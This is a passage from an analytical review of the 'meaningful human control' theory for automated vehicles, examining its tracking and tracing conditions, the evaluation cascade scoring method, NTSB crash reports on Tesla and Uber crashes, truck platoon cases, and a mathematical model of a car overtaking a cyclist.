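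| Tracking: regulations | Stay behind a solid line | Cameras, automation, road markings | Left out as too complex |
| Tracking: society's values | Accept only so much risk to cyclists | None directly | Left out as too complex |
| Tracing: knowledge | Know how the car behaves near cyclists | Driver's attributes and cognition | Equation with assumed values |
| Tracing: capacity | Carry out the manoeuvre safely | Driver's state and perception, controls, automation | Equation with assumed values |
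| Tracing: accepted values | Know that a close pass is wrong | Driver's moral understanding | Left out as too complex |
| Tracing: own role | Accept responsibility for a close pass | Driver's moral understanding | Assumed to be met |

Calvert and Mecacci's list of vehicle components includes pedals and a steering wheel but no screen, warning or setting, so it omits the interface through which a driver's wish would reach the automation. This is surprising, since Santoni de Sio and colleagues consider interfaces promising for engaging drivers. They report a review of 340 papers on the subject and conclude that such interfaces are still at an early stage.

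Santoni de Sio and colleagues also explain which links they could not formalise. Researchers know something about how drivers learn and how moral responsibility influences tracking, but not enough to write general equations without making assumptions. The link between society's values and how much danger people accept remains purely conceptual, because the team could not make even reasonable assumptions about those values or their influence.

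The rows with equations cover safe distance, travel time and skill, which a developer might well model without knowing about meaningful human control. The rows on values and responsibility, which set the theory apart, mostly have no equations. Calvert and Mecacci acknowledge this gap and invite other researchers to work on the more distal parts.

### When reasons conflict

In their interviews, Suryana and colleagues gave the experts a case in which the sub-conditions conflict. An automated car is taking a passenger to an important meeting, and at its current speed they will arrive on time. It comes up behind a cyclist riding at half that speed. The car may not cross the solid double yellow lines to overtake, but the opposite lane is empty.

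The passenger has a reason to want the car to overtake, and the authority that painted the lines has a reason to want it not to. The cyclist has reasons on both sides, since being passed closely and being followed closely are both frightening. A speed limit could also complicate the case, because the car might have to exceed it to get back into its lane quickly.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give a simple example of an algorithm a car could use to handle such conflicts. The car ignores any proximal reason that conflicts with a more distal one, then responds to the most proximal reason that remains. They illustrate this with two imaginary drivers on a foggy night. Lucy is steering by hand and doesn't see a wreck ahead. Her car swerves around it, because her intention to drive straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John reaches the same wreck and wants to drive past without helping.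 His car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because the duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home.

Lucy would presumably be grateful, but John's case is much more controversial. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they aren't necessarily campaigning for cars like his, and that another policy could give users' own reasons more weight.

In the cyclist example, the algorithm seems to keep the car behind the yellow lines, but it might permit overtaking through the empty lane if that is safer than following the cyclist closely for several minutes. The lines exist for safety, a value even more distal than the rule. The algorithm also can't settle a conflict between the passenger's wish to pass now and the cyclist's wish for more room, because the two are about equally proximal.

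*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) instead scores how well the car's behaviour satisfies the driver, the cyclist and the policymaker. The car plans a new path when a score falls below a set minimum. In the paper's simulation, the car overtakes, which helps the driver but briefly breaks the lane rule. Serious attempts to implement tracking can therefore produce either a car that waits or one that overtakes.

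Both approaches also seem to require a machine that can recognise reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio answer that the system includes people and roads as well as software. For instance, a kerb between cars and cyclists protects cyclists without recognising any reasons. *CARE-Drive* (2026) describes a way to test the more ambitious option, in which the software itself recognises reasons. The method puts competing reasons into the instructions for vision-language models (AI models that process images and text) and examines how those reasons influence the models' decisions about overtaking a cyclist.

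### Leaving the answer to society

Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that choosing the relevant agents and reasons is mostly a matter for society, and that nobody can or should standardise the choice once and for all. This is a reasonable position for a general theory. Legislatures already balance drivers' time against other people's safety when they set speed limits, and the balance differs between countries. Calvert and Mecacci give the example of a legal system that allows more freedom to someone rushing to an emergency room than to someone rushing to work.

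Societies have decided only some of what a car's software needs. A law can forbid crossing a line without specifying how many seconds a car may follow close behind a cyclist. For the supervision framework, Suryana and colleagues had to choose such thresholds and how quickly each person's satisfaction drops once the car crosses them. They drew on research about cyclists and drivers, but engineers still made the choice. Asking experts doesn't replace a public decision either. Twelve of the 18 interviewees were academics, and the group disagreed about whether traffic law is a strict minimum or can give way to safety and fairness.

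Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warn that a vague idea of "relevance" could lead to arbitrary design choices, and they propose the proximity scale partly to prevent this. But the scale only orders reasons that somebody has already selected.

Researchers also define "reason" differently. Santoni de Sio and colleagues include all of a person's intentions, goals and plans. In the interview study, Suryana and colleagues count only considerations that justify an action. If a driver wants to frighten a cyclist by passing closely, a car that prevents this fails to track a reason under the first definition but not under the second, because wanting to frighten the cyclist doesn't justify the pass.

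Veluwenkamp's deeper objection is that if tracking matters for deciding who is responsible, as its supporters say, the theory is incompatible with moral theories on which reasons are agent-neutral, including many versions of consequentialism. On those theories, the fact that a manoeuvre would injure a cyclist counts against it for everyone, so it is a mistake to ask whose reason it is. Veluwenkamp suggests three ways supporters could respond, so the objection may not defeat the theory, but it means that sorting reasons by agent isn't morally neutral.

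Assessors can't wait for society to settle whose reasons count and in what order, but they can state their own choices before they examine the car. They can then report that a car that stays behind the cyclist tracks the lane rule but not the passenger's wish to be on time. People who object to the ranking can challenge it without disputing what the car did.

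## Scoring human control by judgement

Once assessors have stated whose reasons count, they have to judge how well a particular car meets the conditions. Calvert and colleagues proposed the evaluation cascade in the 2019 paper that divided the road automation system into four subsystems. The cascade is a table that scores the tracing condition in four steps. Members of the Delft group have also assessed crashes and imaginary cases in words, without scores. These assessments are a useful check on the cascade because the two methods give different results in one important kind of case.

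### The evaluation cascade

Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe the four aspects as operational control, human involvement, a person's ability to understand and use the system, and a person's ability to understand their own moral responsibility for it. The last two make up tracing. The first two are preconditions for human control, because something must operate the vehicle and a human must be involved.

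An assessor scores each person who might be in control, such as the driver or a designer, on every aspect. The scale has six points and a maximum of 5. It is a Likert scale, which psychologists use to record how strongly people perceive something. The score for an aspect is the highest that anyone gets on it, but it can't exceed the score for the aspect before:

s_k = min(s_(k−1), max x_k)

Here x_k stands for the individual scores on aspect k, and s_k is the aspect's resulting score. The first aspect has no cap. The score for moral awareness, the last aspect, is the system's final score.

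Santoni de Sio and colleagues use the highest score because one person who does perfectly on an aspect may already guarantee control. They cap it because later aspects depend on earlier ones. Excellent knowledge of a car helps little if the person who has it plays no part in designing, supervising or driving the car.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues report one of the 2019 paper's four application examples, a dual-mode car that a person can drive by hand or leave to the automation. The car scores 5, 4, 2 and 2, so its final score is 2 out of 5. The right-hand column of the table below was derived by working backwards from the rule.

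| Aspect | Published score | Best individual score this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control | 5 | 5 |
| Human involvement | 4 | 4 |
| Understanding of the system | 2 | 2 |
| Awareness of moral responsibility | 2 | 2 to 5 |

If the published 2 for moral awareness is a capped score, the best individual score could have been anything from 2 to 5. A manufacturer would want to know which, because a 5 would mean that people only need to learn more about the car, while a 2 would mean that they also need to learn what they are responsible for. Assessors should therefore publish the individual scores along with the final one.

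Applying the rule four times gives the lowest of the four highest scores. The order of the aspects affects where the drop first appears but not the result. For the dual-mode car, the drop first appears at understanding, and raising human involvement from 4 to 5 would not change the result.

Operational control is an odd aspect to include. Santoni de Sio and colleagues seem to credit the 5 and the 4 to the automation, although their rule counts only human agents. If an assessor follows the rule strictly, a robotaxi gets the lowest possible score for operational control because nobody steers or brakes it, and the cap carries that score through to the final score. But the central idea of meaningful human control is that people can have it without touching the controls. If the automation counts too, the robotaxi gets a 5, and so does practically every other car, since something is always steering.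 The aspect doesn't help to distinguish well-controlled cars from badly controlled ones in either case, so an assessor could probably leave it out.

### When nobody has both halves

Tracing requires one person who has both the technical understanding and the moral awareness. Santoni de Sio and colleagues state this requirement, but the cascade doesn't check it, because it takes the highest score on each aspect separately, and those scores can come from different people. The next table illustrates this with invented scores.

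| | Operational control | Human involvement | Understanding | Moral awareness | Lower of understanding and awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Designer | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The driver accepts full responsibility for a car they barely understand, while the designer understands it perfectly but thinks the driver is responsible for what happens on the road. The system scores 5 out of 5 on the cascade, although neither person meets the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warned about this split between understanding and responsibility in 2018, with their example of programmers and commanders.

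The remedy is to score each person first. The assessor takes the lower of each person's scores for understanding and moral awareness, selects the highest result, and then applies the caps from the earlier aspects. The invented system then gets a 1. The earlier aspects can still be scored for the whole system, because tracing allows a designer who never drives to qualify.

Scoring people first can never give a higher result than the cascade, because nobody's score on an aspect can exceed the highest score on it. A low score from the cascade would therefore stay low if people were scored first, and the dual-mode car would get at most 2 either way. The two methods agree whenever the same person is best on both halves, but a high score from the cascade might come from two people who each have half of what tracing requires. Suryana's Delft dissertation includes the proposition that nobody will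 ever hear that a system is fully under meaningful human control. If that is right, a 5 should make an assessor suspicious in any case.

Companies often divide knowledge and responsibility. An engineer knows what the cameras miss, and a manager decides whether to release the car. This can work, but only if the two talk to each other, and the cascade has no step for that. If the manager learns enough from the engineer to judge the risk, the manager's own score for understanding should go up, and scoring people first would register this. Santoni de Sio and colleagues call the table a compressed concept version that users can expand and refine, so they would presumably not object to this change.

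### What the arithmetic assumes

The scores are ordinal, so a 4 is better than a 2 but not necessarily twice as good. Taking the highest or lowest of several scores suits this scale because it uses only their order. Averaging the dual-mode car's scores would give 3.25, but it would treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5 and let good operational control make up for poor understanding.

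The cap also depends on scores being comparable across aspects, so that a 3 for understanding is about as good as a 3 for moral awareness. Suppose a car gets 3 for understanding and 4 for moral awareness, for a final score of 3. An assessor who scored every car two points lower on moral awareness would rank the cars in the same order on that aspect but give this one a final score of 2. Written descriptions of each point on the scale, matched across the aspects, would reduce this problem.

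### Three crashes

Calvert and colleagues' *Gaps in the control* assesses three crashes qualitatively. It draws on preliminary official reports for the Florida and Arizona crashes, and on police statements in the press for the California crash, where the official report was still pending. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has published final reports on the Florida crash, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (NTSB, 2017), and the Arizona crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019). The table combines these accounts.

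| | Florida, May 2016 | Arizona, March 2018 | California, May 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Tesla Autopilot | Uber's test system in a Volvo | Tesla Autopilot |
| Sensors and software | Did not detect a crossing trailer; gave no warning and did not brake | Detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly or predicted her path | Unknown; may have followed an unclear road marking |
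| Person in the driver's seat | Inattentive; took no action | Looking towards her phone; began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact | Unknown |
| Harm | Tesla driver died | Pedestrian died | Tesla driver had minor injuries |

Calvert and colleagues took the system to be the vehicle and its driver. They argued that there are moral, social and legal reasons for a vehicle to brake or swerve when it is about to hit something, and that none of the three vehicles tracked those reasons, because none braked or swerved in time.

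On tracing, they started with the drivers. They doubted that the drivers had enough knowledge and capacity, since none avoided the crash and research suggests that people are poor at monitoring automation. They thought the moral half was easier to satisfy, since a driver should be able to understand that failing at the task may endanger people and that others may hold the driver responsible.

Calvert and colleagues reached the opposite verdict on the designers. The manufacturers had clearly stated that their cars couldn't cope with every situation and needed a driver's supervision, so the designers evidently knew the limits. But many companies had used such disclaimers to protect themselves from blame, and Calvert and colleagues took this as a sign that designers only partly recognised their own responsibility. They concluded that nobody met both halves of the condition, and that the same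 gap exists generally in cars at levels 1 to 3. They also mentioned approval authorities as possible candidates, particularly in Europe, but didn't assess them.

This case is very close to the invented example above. Only the drivers have the moral awareness, and only the designers have the understanding. The cascade would take its awareness score from the drivers and its understanding score from the designers, so it might well give a respectable result to cars in which Calvert and colleagues found a gap. They gave no numbers for these crashes, so we can't say how high the score would be, but their verbal reasoning, unlike the cascade, follows the definition of tracing.

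The argument is weakest where it infers engineers' moral awareness from a company's disclaimers. A disclaimer is evidence of the company's legal position. The engineers who built the system may feel entirely responsible for it, or may never have thought about their responsibility, and an owner's manual doesn't show which. An assessor would have to ask them, or check whether they were able to delay a release and ever did so.

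### What the final reports change

The Florida report describes the driver's state, which Calvert and colleagues had listed as unknown. According to EHS Today (2017), a workplace safety magazine, the driver had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes the car was on Autopilot. The car was travelling at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. The NTSB found that he relied too much on the automation, and that Autopilot's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

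The NTSB, however, put the truck driver's failure to give way first. The truck driver does not appear in the Delft analysis because Calvert and colleagues had limited the system to one vehicle and its driver. That boundary is reasonable for studying Autopilot, but it means the analysis can't show whether anyone was in a position to prevent the crash, since it excludes one person who could have done so.

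The Arizona report changes the verdict more. NTSB ruled out the operator's knowledge of the automated system as a factor, and found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact if she had been paying attention. She therefore seems to have had the knowledge that tracing requires, and enough time to react. She lacked sustained attention, and NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works.

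The people behind Uber's Arizona car apparently failed on understanding as well as on responsibility, a worse result than Calvert and colleagues assumed. They had deduced from the manufacturers' warnings that designers understood the limits of the whole system, including the human driver. But the NTSB found that Uber's self-driving unit had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency or developed effective measures against it. The unit had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, and it made them available again only after the crash.

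NTSB also mentioned the pedestrian, who crossed away from a crosswalk, possibly with impaired judgement, and Arizona's transport department, which did too little to oversee testing. NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the failures of the system and the operator symptoms of a deeper problem, the company's ineffective safety culture, as reported in *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture* (Transport Topics). None of the four aspects in the cascade covers safety culture directly, so an assessor would have to reflect it in the scores of particular managers.

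The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and its "probable cause" is not a finding of responsibility. Its reports are good evidence of what people knew and could have done, but it is mostly outside the agency's remit to assess whether those people understood their own moral responsibility.

The California case provides very little support for the general conclusion about levels 1 to 3. Calvert and colleagues listed the automation's performance and the driver's state and actions as unknown, yet they included this driver when they concluded that the drivers lacked the capacity to monitor. (*Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (NTSB, 2020) covers a different Tesla crash in California, which happened in Mountain View in March 2018.) The general conclusion therefore depends on two other crashes and on the research about monitoring, which provides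 most of the support.

### Truck platoons

Platoons make tracing harder because several drivers share control of one formation. In 2021, Calvert and colleagues assessed the drivers, the vehicle design and outside parties such as road authorities. They used the platooning levels from the European ENSEMBLE project. In supported platooning, drivers keep monitoring the road and take over when the system can't continue. In autonomous platooning, the system has to bring the trucks to a safe stop by itself.

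The driver of the leading truck has the clearest role but may be responsible for every truck behind. That driver must know where the platooning system works and when and how to intervene, and may also have to watch a distracting extra screen. Calvert and colleagues ask whether a following driver's continued attention means anything if that driver is not actually in control.

The vehicle design adds a problem called "flickering" in and out of the operational design domain. After roadworks, for instance, lane markings may be missing for a short stretch. The system leaves its domain and may be back inside before a driver could have taken over. An emergency stop on a motorway would be an overreaction, but carrying on means driving in conditions the designers had excluded.

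#### The work zone

In the first of two hypothetical cases, three trucks approach a work zone that closes their lane. The leading driver sees it and expects the system to change lanes. When it doesn't, the driver takes over and swerves into the open lane a few tens of metres before the closure. This manoeuvre is too sharp for the following trucks to copy automatically, so the second truck signals its driver to take over, with 1.5 seconds and about 30 metres left. That driver can't react in time, and both following trucks crash into the work zone.

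The figure of 1.5 seconds is realistic enough for this argument. Calvert and colleagues cite a simulator study by Zhang and colleagues (2019) of 22 professional truck drivers. Drivers who were monitoring the system needed 2 to 3 seconds on average to take back control. At 20 metres per second, a truck covers 40 to 60 metres in that time, so even an attentive driver would usually have been too late.

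Calvert and colleagues judged that the platoon largely met the tracking condition, since it was following its route and an emergency swerve was outside its domain. They found the failure in tracing. The leading driver had misunderstood what the system would do, and the following drivers had monitored correctly but couldn't act. They ruled out the designers too, because the trucks had left the domain the designers had built the system for.

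That last step doesn't follow, because the tracing condition concerns what a person understands and accepts, and a designer can understand what happens when a truck leaves its domain. Somebody decided that the system would give the driver 1.5 seconds to take over. If that person knew how long drivers need and accepted responsibility for the result, they would meet the tracing condition and also be seriously at fault.

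They add that human control was already lacking before the crash, although it might have gone unnoticed. This seems right, because the second driver could not realistically have avoided a sudden obstacle anywhere on the motorway, and the work zone only revealed that problem.

#### The route to the port

In the other case, five trucks are heading for a seaport. Some roads are closed, and the leading driver decides on the spot to leave the motorway early. Some of the drivers behind notice, take back the steering and stay on the planned route. The others follow the leader and end up stranded in a suburb. The company's operations manager blames every driver who arrived late.

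The leading driver meets both conditions. The platoon did what that driver wanted, and a trained professional should know that the other trucks would follow. The following trucks respond if their drivers grab the wheel, but not to the drivers' plan to stay on the agreed route. Calvert and colleagues conclude that the manager is relying on operational control alone. All the drivers could in principle have steered away, but the design made this difficult and they had very little notice.

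The case also shows a limit of scoring by the highest-scoring individual. The leading driver does well on understanding and moral awareness, so both the cascade and the version that scores people first would give the platoon a good result, even though the drivers behind have much less control. An assessor should therefore score each truck separately and count the leading driver as one of the people who might control it.

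From these cases, Calvert and colleagues recommend that platoons be able to keep driving safely for a while outside their domain, because an emergency stop is sometimes impossible or dangerous. They also recommend special training for drivers, perhaps modelled on that of airline pilots, and argue that it is often unreasonable to name someone as liable if that person had no real chance to intervene. They wrote both stories to bring out problems of control, so the cases show how a platoon can fail but not how often it would.

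### Would two assessors agree?

Santoni de Sio and colleagues call the cascade a subjective evaluation, so it matters a great deal whether two people who score the same car get similar results. Nobody appears to have tested this. Several features of the cascade make disagreement likely.

The result also depends on which people the assessor chooses to score. Because the cascade takes the highest score, adding a candidate can raise the result but never lower it. An assessor who spends a week interviewing a manufacturer's engineers may find one who understands everything, whom an assessor who looks only at the driver would miss. The component taxonomy could help, because assessors who use the same list to identify who designed, approved or maintains each part will at least start with similar candidates.

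Scores can also differ because "understand and use the system" combines knowledge of the system with the capacity to use it. The instructions would allow one assessor to give the Arizona operator a 4 because the NTSB found no problem with her knowledge, and another to give her a 1 because she didn't watch the road. The platoon study uses Calvert and Mecacci's finer division of tracing, which separates knowledge from capacity and should leave less room for such differences.

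The final score can also hide disagreement between assessors. Suppose two assessors give a car 2 and 4 for understanding. If both give it 5 for every other aspect, their final scores are 2 and 4. If both instead give it 1 for human involvement, both final scores are 1. A test of agreement should therefore report the scores for each aspect as well as the final score.

The group's own verdicts are not entirely consistent either. *Gaps in the control* treats the Tesla's failure to brake for a parked police car as enough to show that it didn't track human reasons. In the platoon study, two trucks drive into a work zone, but the platoon is still judged to largely track human reasons because the manoeuvre was outside its domain. Calvert, Mecacci and Heikoop co-wrote both papers. The earlier standard seems better, because under the later one a manufacturer could improve its tracking by excluding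 more situations from the domain without changing the trucks.

Two American agencies reached different conclusions about the 2016 Florida crash. In *Investigation PE 16-007*, the road safety regulator NHTSA's inquiry into possible defects, Habib recorded that the car gave no warning and the driver took no action. In *Reliance on autonomous systems the cause of fatal Tesla crash with tractor-trailer* (2017), the trade magazine CCJ summarised the government's conclusion as driver inattention. Later that year, NTSB blamed both inattention and Autopilot's design. The conclusions aren't directly comparable, because one agency was looking for a defect and the other for causes. Still, an assessor who had read only the first conclusion would have had less reason to examine the designers.

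Later work at Delft hasn't settled the matter. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) judged tracing from interviews with Tesla users, using criteria from Tesla's instructions. They counted staying alert and keeping both hands on the wheel as "knowledge", though others might reasonably call these behaviour. Their method section gives no figure for agreement between the people who classified the answers.

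Research on car interfaces offers a more careful model. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2023) found no clear criteria for scoring the interfaces of automated cars, so its researchers wrote questions based on a literature review and expert interviews. They then had interface designers rank the questions, and settled on 15 items scored on a seven-point scale. The cascade has only four items, each much broader than a question about a display.

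Testing whether assessors agree when they use the cascade would not be difficult. Perhaps ten assessors could score the same twenty cars from identical files, without talking to each other. The usual statistic for ordinal scores is weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and treats a difference of three points as worse than a difference of one. The files would have to include interviews and company documents as well as driving data, because Suryana concluded from his simulator research that tracing can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

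### The hindsight objection

Almost everyone connected with a car has a reason to want it not to crash. If tracking means responding to such reasons, an assessor can look back at any crash and call it a failure of tracking, so the condition would add no information beyond the fact that the car crashed.

The analysis of the three crashes is open to this objection. Calvert and colleagues fault the tracking in each case because the car should have avoided something and didn't. Part of their argument about tracing has the same form, because they infer that the drivers lacked the capacity to monitor partly from the drivers' failure to take suitable action. They deny that an accident always indicates a loss of control, and point out that human drivers might have crashed too. But they don't explain how to tell which crashes indicate a loss of control and which don't.

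The platoon study shows that the group doesn't simply equate a crash with a tracking failure. In the route case, the platoon fails to track the following drivers' plans although nobody crashes, and in the work zone there is a crash although tracking is largely intact. But these verdicts can't serve as a test, given the inconsistency over the police car.

The definition of tracking provides a better test, because it also covers what the system would do in other circumstances. Suppose a child runs into the road five metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h. The car reaches the child in 0.6 seconds, and no car or driver could stop in time. If the same car reliably stops for children who appear 20 metres ahead, and slows down beside parked cars that might hide a child, the crash is weak evidence against tracking. In the Florida crash, by contrast, NTSB listed sight distance among the factors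 that did not affect the crash, so the trailer could be seen, and the Tesla didn't respond. An assessor could then check whether the same thing happens with trailers of other colours, at other heights and in other light. If it does, the failure is general, and the assessor would have found it even if this driver had looked up and braked.

A later crash provides some evidence of this kind. After the 2016 crash, Good Morning America reported, Sumwalt said that Tesla had let the driver use Autopilot outside the environment it was designed for. In 2019 another Tesla drove under a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, with an inattentive driver who relied too much on the automation. The NTSB again named the system's design as a contributing factor, together with Tesla's failure to limit its use to suitable conditions. Anyone who had recorded this weakness in 2017 would have made a prediction that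 came true. One repetition doesn't prove much, since Teslas covered an enormous distance between the two crashes, but unlike a verdict after the event, the prediction could have turned out to be wrong.

Assessors could score car models when they go on sale and check years later whether the low scorers had more of the failures that the scores implied. Researchers could run a quicker experiment by giving two groups of assessors the same file on a car and a journey, and telling only one group that the journey ended in a crash. The difference between the groups' scores would measure the effect of hindsight. Suryana and colleagues note that earlier assessments of meaningful human control relied mainly on hypothetical scenarios or on analyses after an incident. Hypothetical scenarios have the same problem, because whoever writes one also knows how it ends.

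## A mathematical model of human control

Assessors can score the same car differently, and knowing how a journey ended may influence their scores. A formula leaves less to their judgment, because the same inputs always give the same result. In 2020, Calvert and Mecacci proposed a formula for an automated car overtaking a cyclist and presented it as a first quantifiable version of meaningful human control for road traffic.

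### The street and the cyclist

A level 4 car is driving along a city street with traffic in both directions when it comes up behind a cyclist. There is limited but enough room to pass. The software has to determine when to pull out and how much space to leave between the car and the cyclist on one side and the centre line on the other.

The cyclist rides at a constant 4 metres per second (about 14 km/h), and the car's desired speed is 12 metres per second (about 43 km/h). To get past, the car has to gain 12 metres on the cyclist. This distance consists of 5 metres of following distance, 5 metres for the car's length and a buffer of 2 metres. At a speed difference of 8 metres per second, this takes 1.5 seconds.

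The cyclist also weaves from side to side around a line half a metre from the kerb:

w_cyc(t) = m1 · sin(t / −5) + m2 · M(t)

Here w_cyc is the sideways movement in metres, t is time, and M(t) is a random number between 0 and 1. The value of m1 is 0.6, and m2 is apparently 0.2, although a misprint labels both values m1. The cyclist therefore swings through about 1.2 metres even without the random part. Calvert and Mecacci treat the car and the cyclist as points and subtract their widths from the lane, which leaves a free width of 1.2 metres. The cyclist is unusually unsteady, since the swing is as wide as this free width.

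The simulation runs 200 encounters, each lasting up to 600 steps of 0.1 seconds, so the car has 60 seconds to pass. Once it pulls out, it completes the manoeuvre regardless of what the cyclist does. If the cyclist swerves into its path, the distance between them falls to zero and the encounter counts as a bad experience. The two would then collide unless the car took evasive action.

### The equations

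The control score is a plain sum:

MHC = Tracking + Tracing

Tracking is also a sum, of two human reasons:

Tracking = R_safe + R_dur

R_safe stands for a general moral intention not to cause an accident or make anyone feel unsafe, which Calvert and Mecacci class as tactical. R_dur stands for the driver's strategic wish to finish the trip quickly.

The safety value combines two logarithms, one for the car's distance from the cyclist and one for its distance from the centre line. Both rise with distance and fall with speed. Calvert and Mecacci chose logarithms because driving very close to something is severely dangerous, but the danger eases quickly as the gap widens. They then limit the result to the range from 0 to 1:

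R_safe = max(min(safety, 1), 0)

The duration value has one part for time and one for speed:

R_dur = c1 · f(T) + (1 − c1) · (v0 − |v − v0|) / v0

T is the time the car takes to pass the cyclist, v is the car's speed and v0 is its desired speed. The function f(T) is 1 divided by a root of T, so its value falls as the car takes longer. The weight c1 is 0.8. A car driving at exactly its desired speed gets the full 0.2 from the second part, however long it has waited.

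Tracing is a product of knowledge (Kn) and capacity (Cap):

Tracing = Kn · Cap

Kn = d1 + (1 − 1/k^h) · (1 − d1)

Cap = d2 + min(1 − q · n/k, 1) · (1 − d2)

In these formulas, k is the number of encounters so far and n is the number of bad ones. The base levels d1 and d2 are 0.4 and 0.5, and q, which sets how heavily bad experiences count, is 2. The exponent h determines how fast knowledge grows with experience, but the list of parameter values omits it.

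The software then calculates a decision value:

D = 2 · Kn · Cap · R_safe − R_dur

The car overtakes as soon as D is above zero. Calvert and Mecacci included the 2 to balance the terms and say it has no physical meaning. R_dur has a minus sign because it measures how well the car is currently satisfying the wish to be quick. When the car has only just caught up with the cyclist, it has lost little time, so overtaking is not urgent. R_dur falls while the car waits, until D becomes positive.

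Within an encounter, the software keeps adjusting the car's speed and its planned distance from the cyclist (w) to make tracking as high as possible:

Tracking(w + 0.01 · n, v) → max

The term 0.01 · n adds one centimetre of distance for every bad experience so far. After each pass, the software updates k and n, and therefore also knowledge and capacity.

### Working through the numbers

Suppose h is 1 and 10 of the first 100 encounters were bad. Knowledge is then 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.994. Capacity is 0.5 + (1 − 2 × 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.9, so tracing is about 0.89. The table compares this car with one on its first encounter. Both cars have the same invented values for the two reasons, 0.6 for safety and 0.7 for duration.

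| | First encounter | After 100 encounters, 10 of them bad |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.4 | 0.994 |
| Capacity | 1 | 0.9 |
| Tracing | 0.4 | 0.89 |
| Tracking | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Control score | 1.7 | 2.19 |
| Decision value D | −0.22 (wait) | 0.37 (overtake) |

The experienced car gets the higher control score even though it has nearly hit ten cyclists and the new car hasn't hit or endangered anyone. With R_dur at 0.7, the experienced car also pulls out once safety exceeds 0.39, while the new car does so only above 0.88.

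Both thresholds fall as the car waits, and the decision rule sets no fixed minimum for safety. If R_dur drops to 0.4, the experienced car accepts a safety value of 0.22 and the new car accepts 0.5. Human drivers get impatient in much the same way, but impatience is a strange thing to build into a model of moral reasons.

The capacity formula also gives odd results when many encounters are bad. The parameter d2 is supposed to be a base level, but capacity falls below it if more than half of the encounters are bad. Capacity reaches zero if all of them are bad, so a car whose first pass went wrong would have none.

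### What the simulation found

Calvert and Mecacci report that bad experiences became rarer as the car gained experience, and the control score rose. They attribute the rise to safety, travel time, and knowledge and capacity together. Speed did not matter, because the car stayed at its desired speed for every acceptable choice of parameters. The software in effect adjusted only the distance.

The results and discussion sections conflict on travel time. In the results, the experienced car passes the cyclist sooner, but the discussion lists longer travel time among the reasons the control score went up. A longer travel time would lower R_dur and with it the score, so the statement in the discussion is almost certainly a mistake.

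Much of the rise in the control score would happen whatever the car did, because the formula for knowledge depends only on the number of encounters. With h at 1, knowledge rises from 0.4 in the first encounter to 0.997 in the 200th. If the car had a bad experience in every tenth encounter and never improved, its capacity would settle at about 0.9, and its tracing would still more than double.

The decline in bad experiences is more informative, because no equation guarantees it. It probably comes mostly from the extra centimetre of distance after each bad pass. The growth in tracing tends to increase bad experiences, since it lets the car pull out with a smaller safety margin.

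### Whose knowledge the model counts

Tracing is about a person's understanding, but Calvert and Mecacci refer to the knowledge and capacity of the "vehicle/driver". Both formulas use only the car's own record.

The tracing value would not change even if the passenger slept through all 200 encounters and the engineers never looked at the data. Kn · Cap is closer to a measure of the car's track record. That is useful, but the tracing condition should detect reliable cars that nobody understands.

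One repair would be to let k count the encounters a particular person has reviewed. An engineer who studies recordings of bad passes and can change the software would gain knowledge with each recording. A car with 200 encounters and no reviewer would stay at the base level, and a software update that changed how the car overtakes would lower the engineer's count. This count would still be a crude measure of understanding, but it would at least describe a person.

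The tracking half has a similar but milder problem. The model assigns the safety reason to nobody in particular and the other reason to a "driver" who isn't driving. It omits both the authority that sets the traffic rules and the possibility that the person in the car takes over. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), an earlier version of the Delft interview study, experts who considered a similar case raised both points, and several expected the driver to take control and overtake.

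### Adding up two necessary conditions

Meaningful human control requires both tracking and tracing. In a passage quoted in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote that untraceable systems are not under such control, "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive they may be".

A sum doesn't capture this, because a high value for tracking can make up for a complete absence of tracing. Suppose one car scores 1.9 for tracking and 0 for tracing, and another scores 1.1 and 0.7. The sums are 1.9 and 1.8, so the car with no tracing gets the higher total.

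Calvert and Mecacci acknowledge that the sum and its equal weights are arbitrary, and say there is no evidence for or against them. Despite the equal weights, tracking can contribute about twice as much as tracing, because it adds two values that each go up to about 1, while tracing is a product that can't exceed 1.

One level down, they multiply knowledge by capacity instead of adding them, because they consider either one irrelevant without the other. For example, knowing how to drive is of no use to someone who can neither move nor give instructions. If tracking and tracing are both necessary, the same argument against adding applies to them.

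Tracking and tracing could be combined by multiplying their values or by taking the lower one. Both rules require the two values to be on the same scale, so tracking has to be halved first. The car without tracing then gets 0 under either rule. The other car has 0.55 for tracking and 0.7 for tracing, so it gets 0.39 by multiplication and 0.55 by the minimum. The minimum seems preferable because, as in the evaluation cascade, it doesn't require 0.8 to be twice as good as 0.4, though it still needs comparable scales.

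However, because the score is the minimum of the two values, a manufacturer that improved tracking in a car with poor tracing would see no change in it. Calvert and Mecacci intend the score mainly for comparisons, such as whether control has increased since an earlier date, and these are more useful if the score reflects every improvement. Publishing both values next to the minimum would solve this problem.

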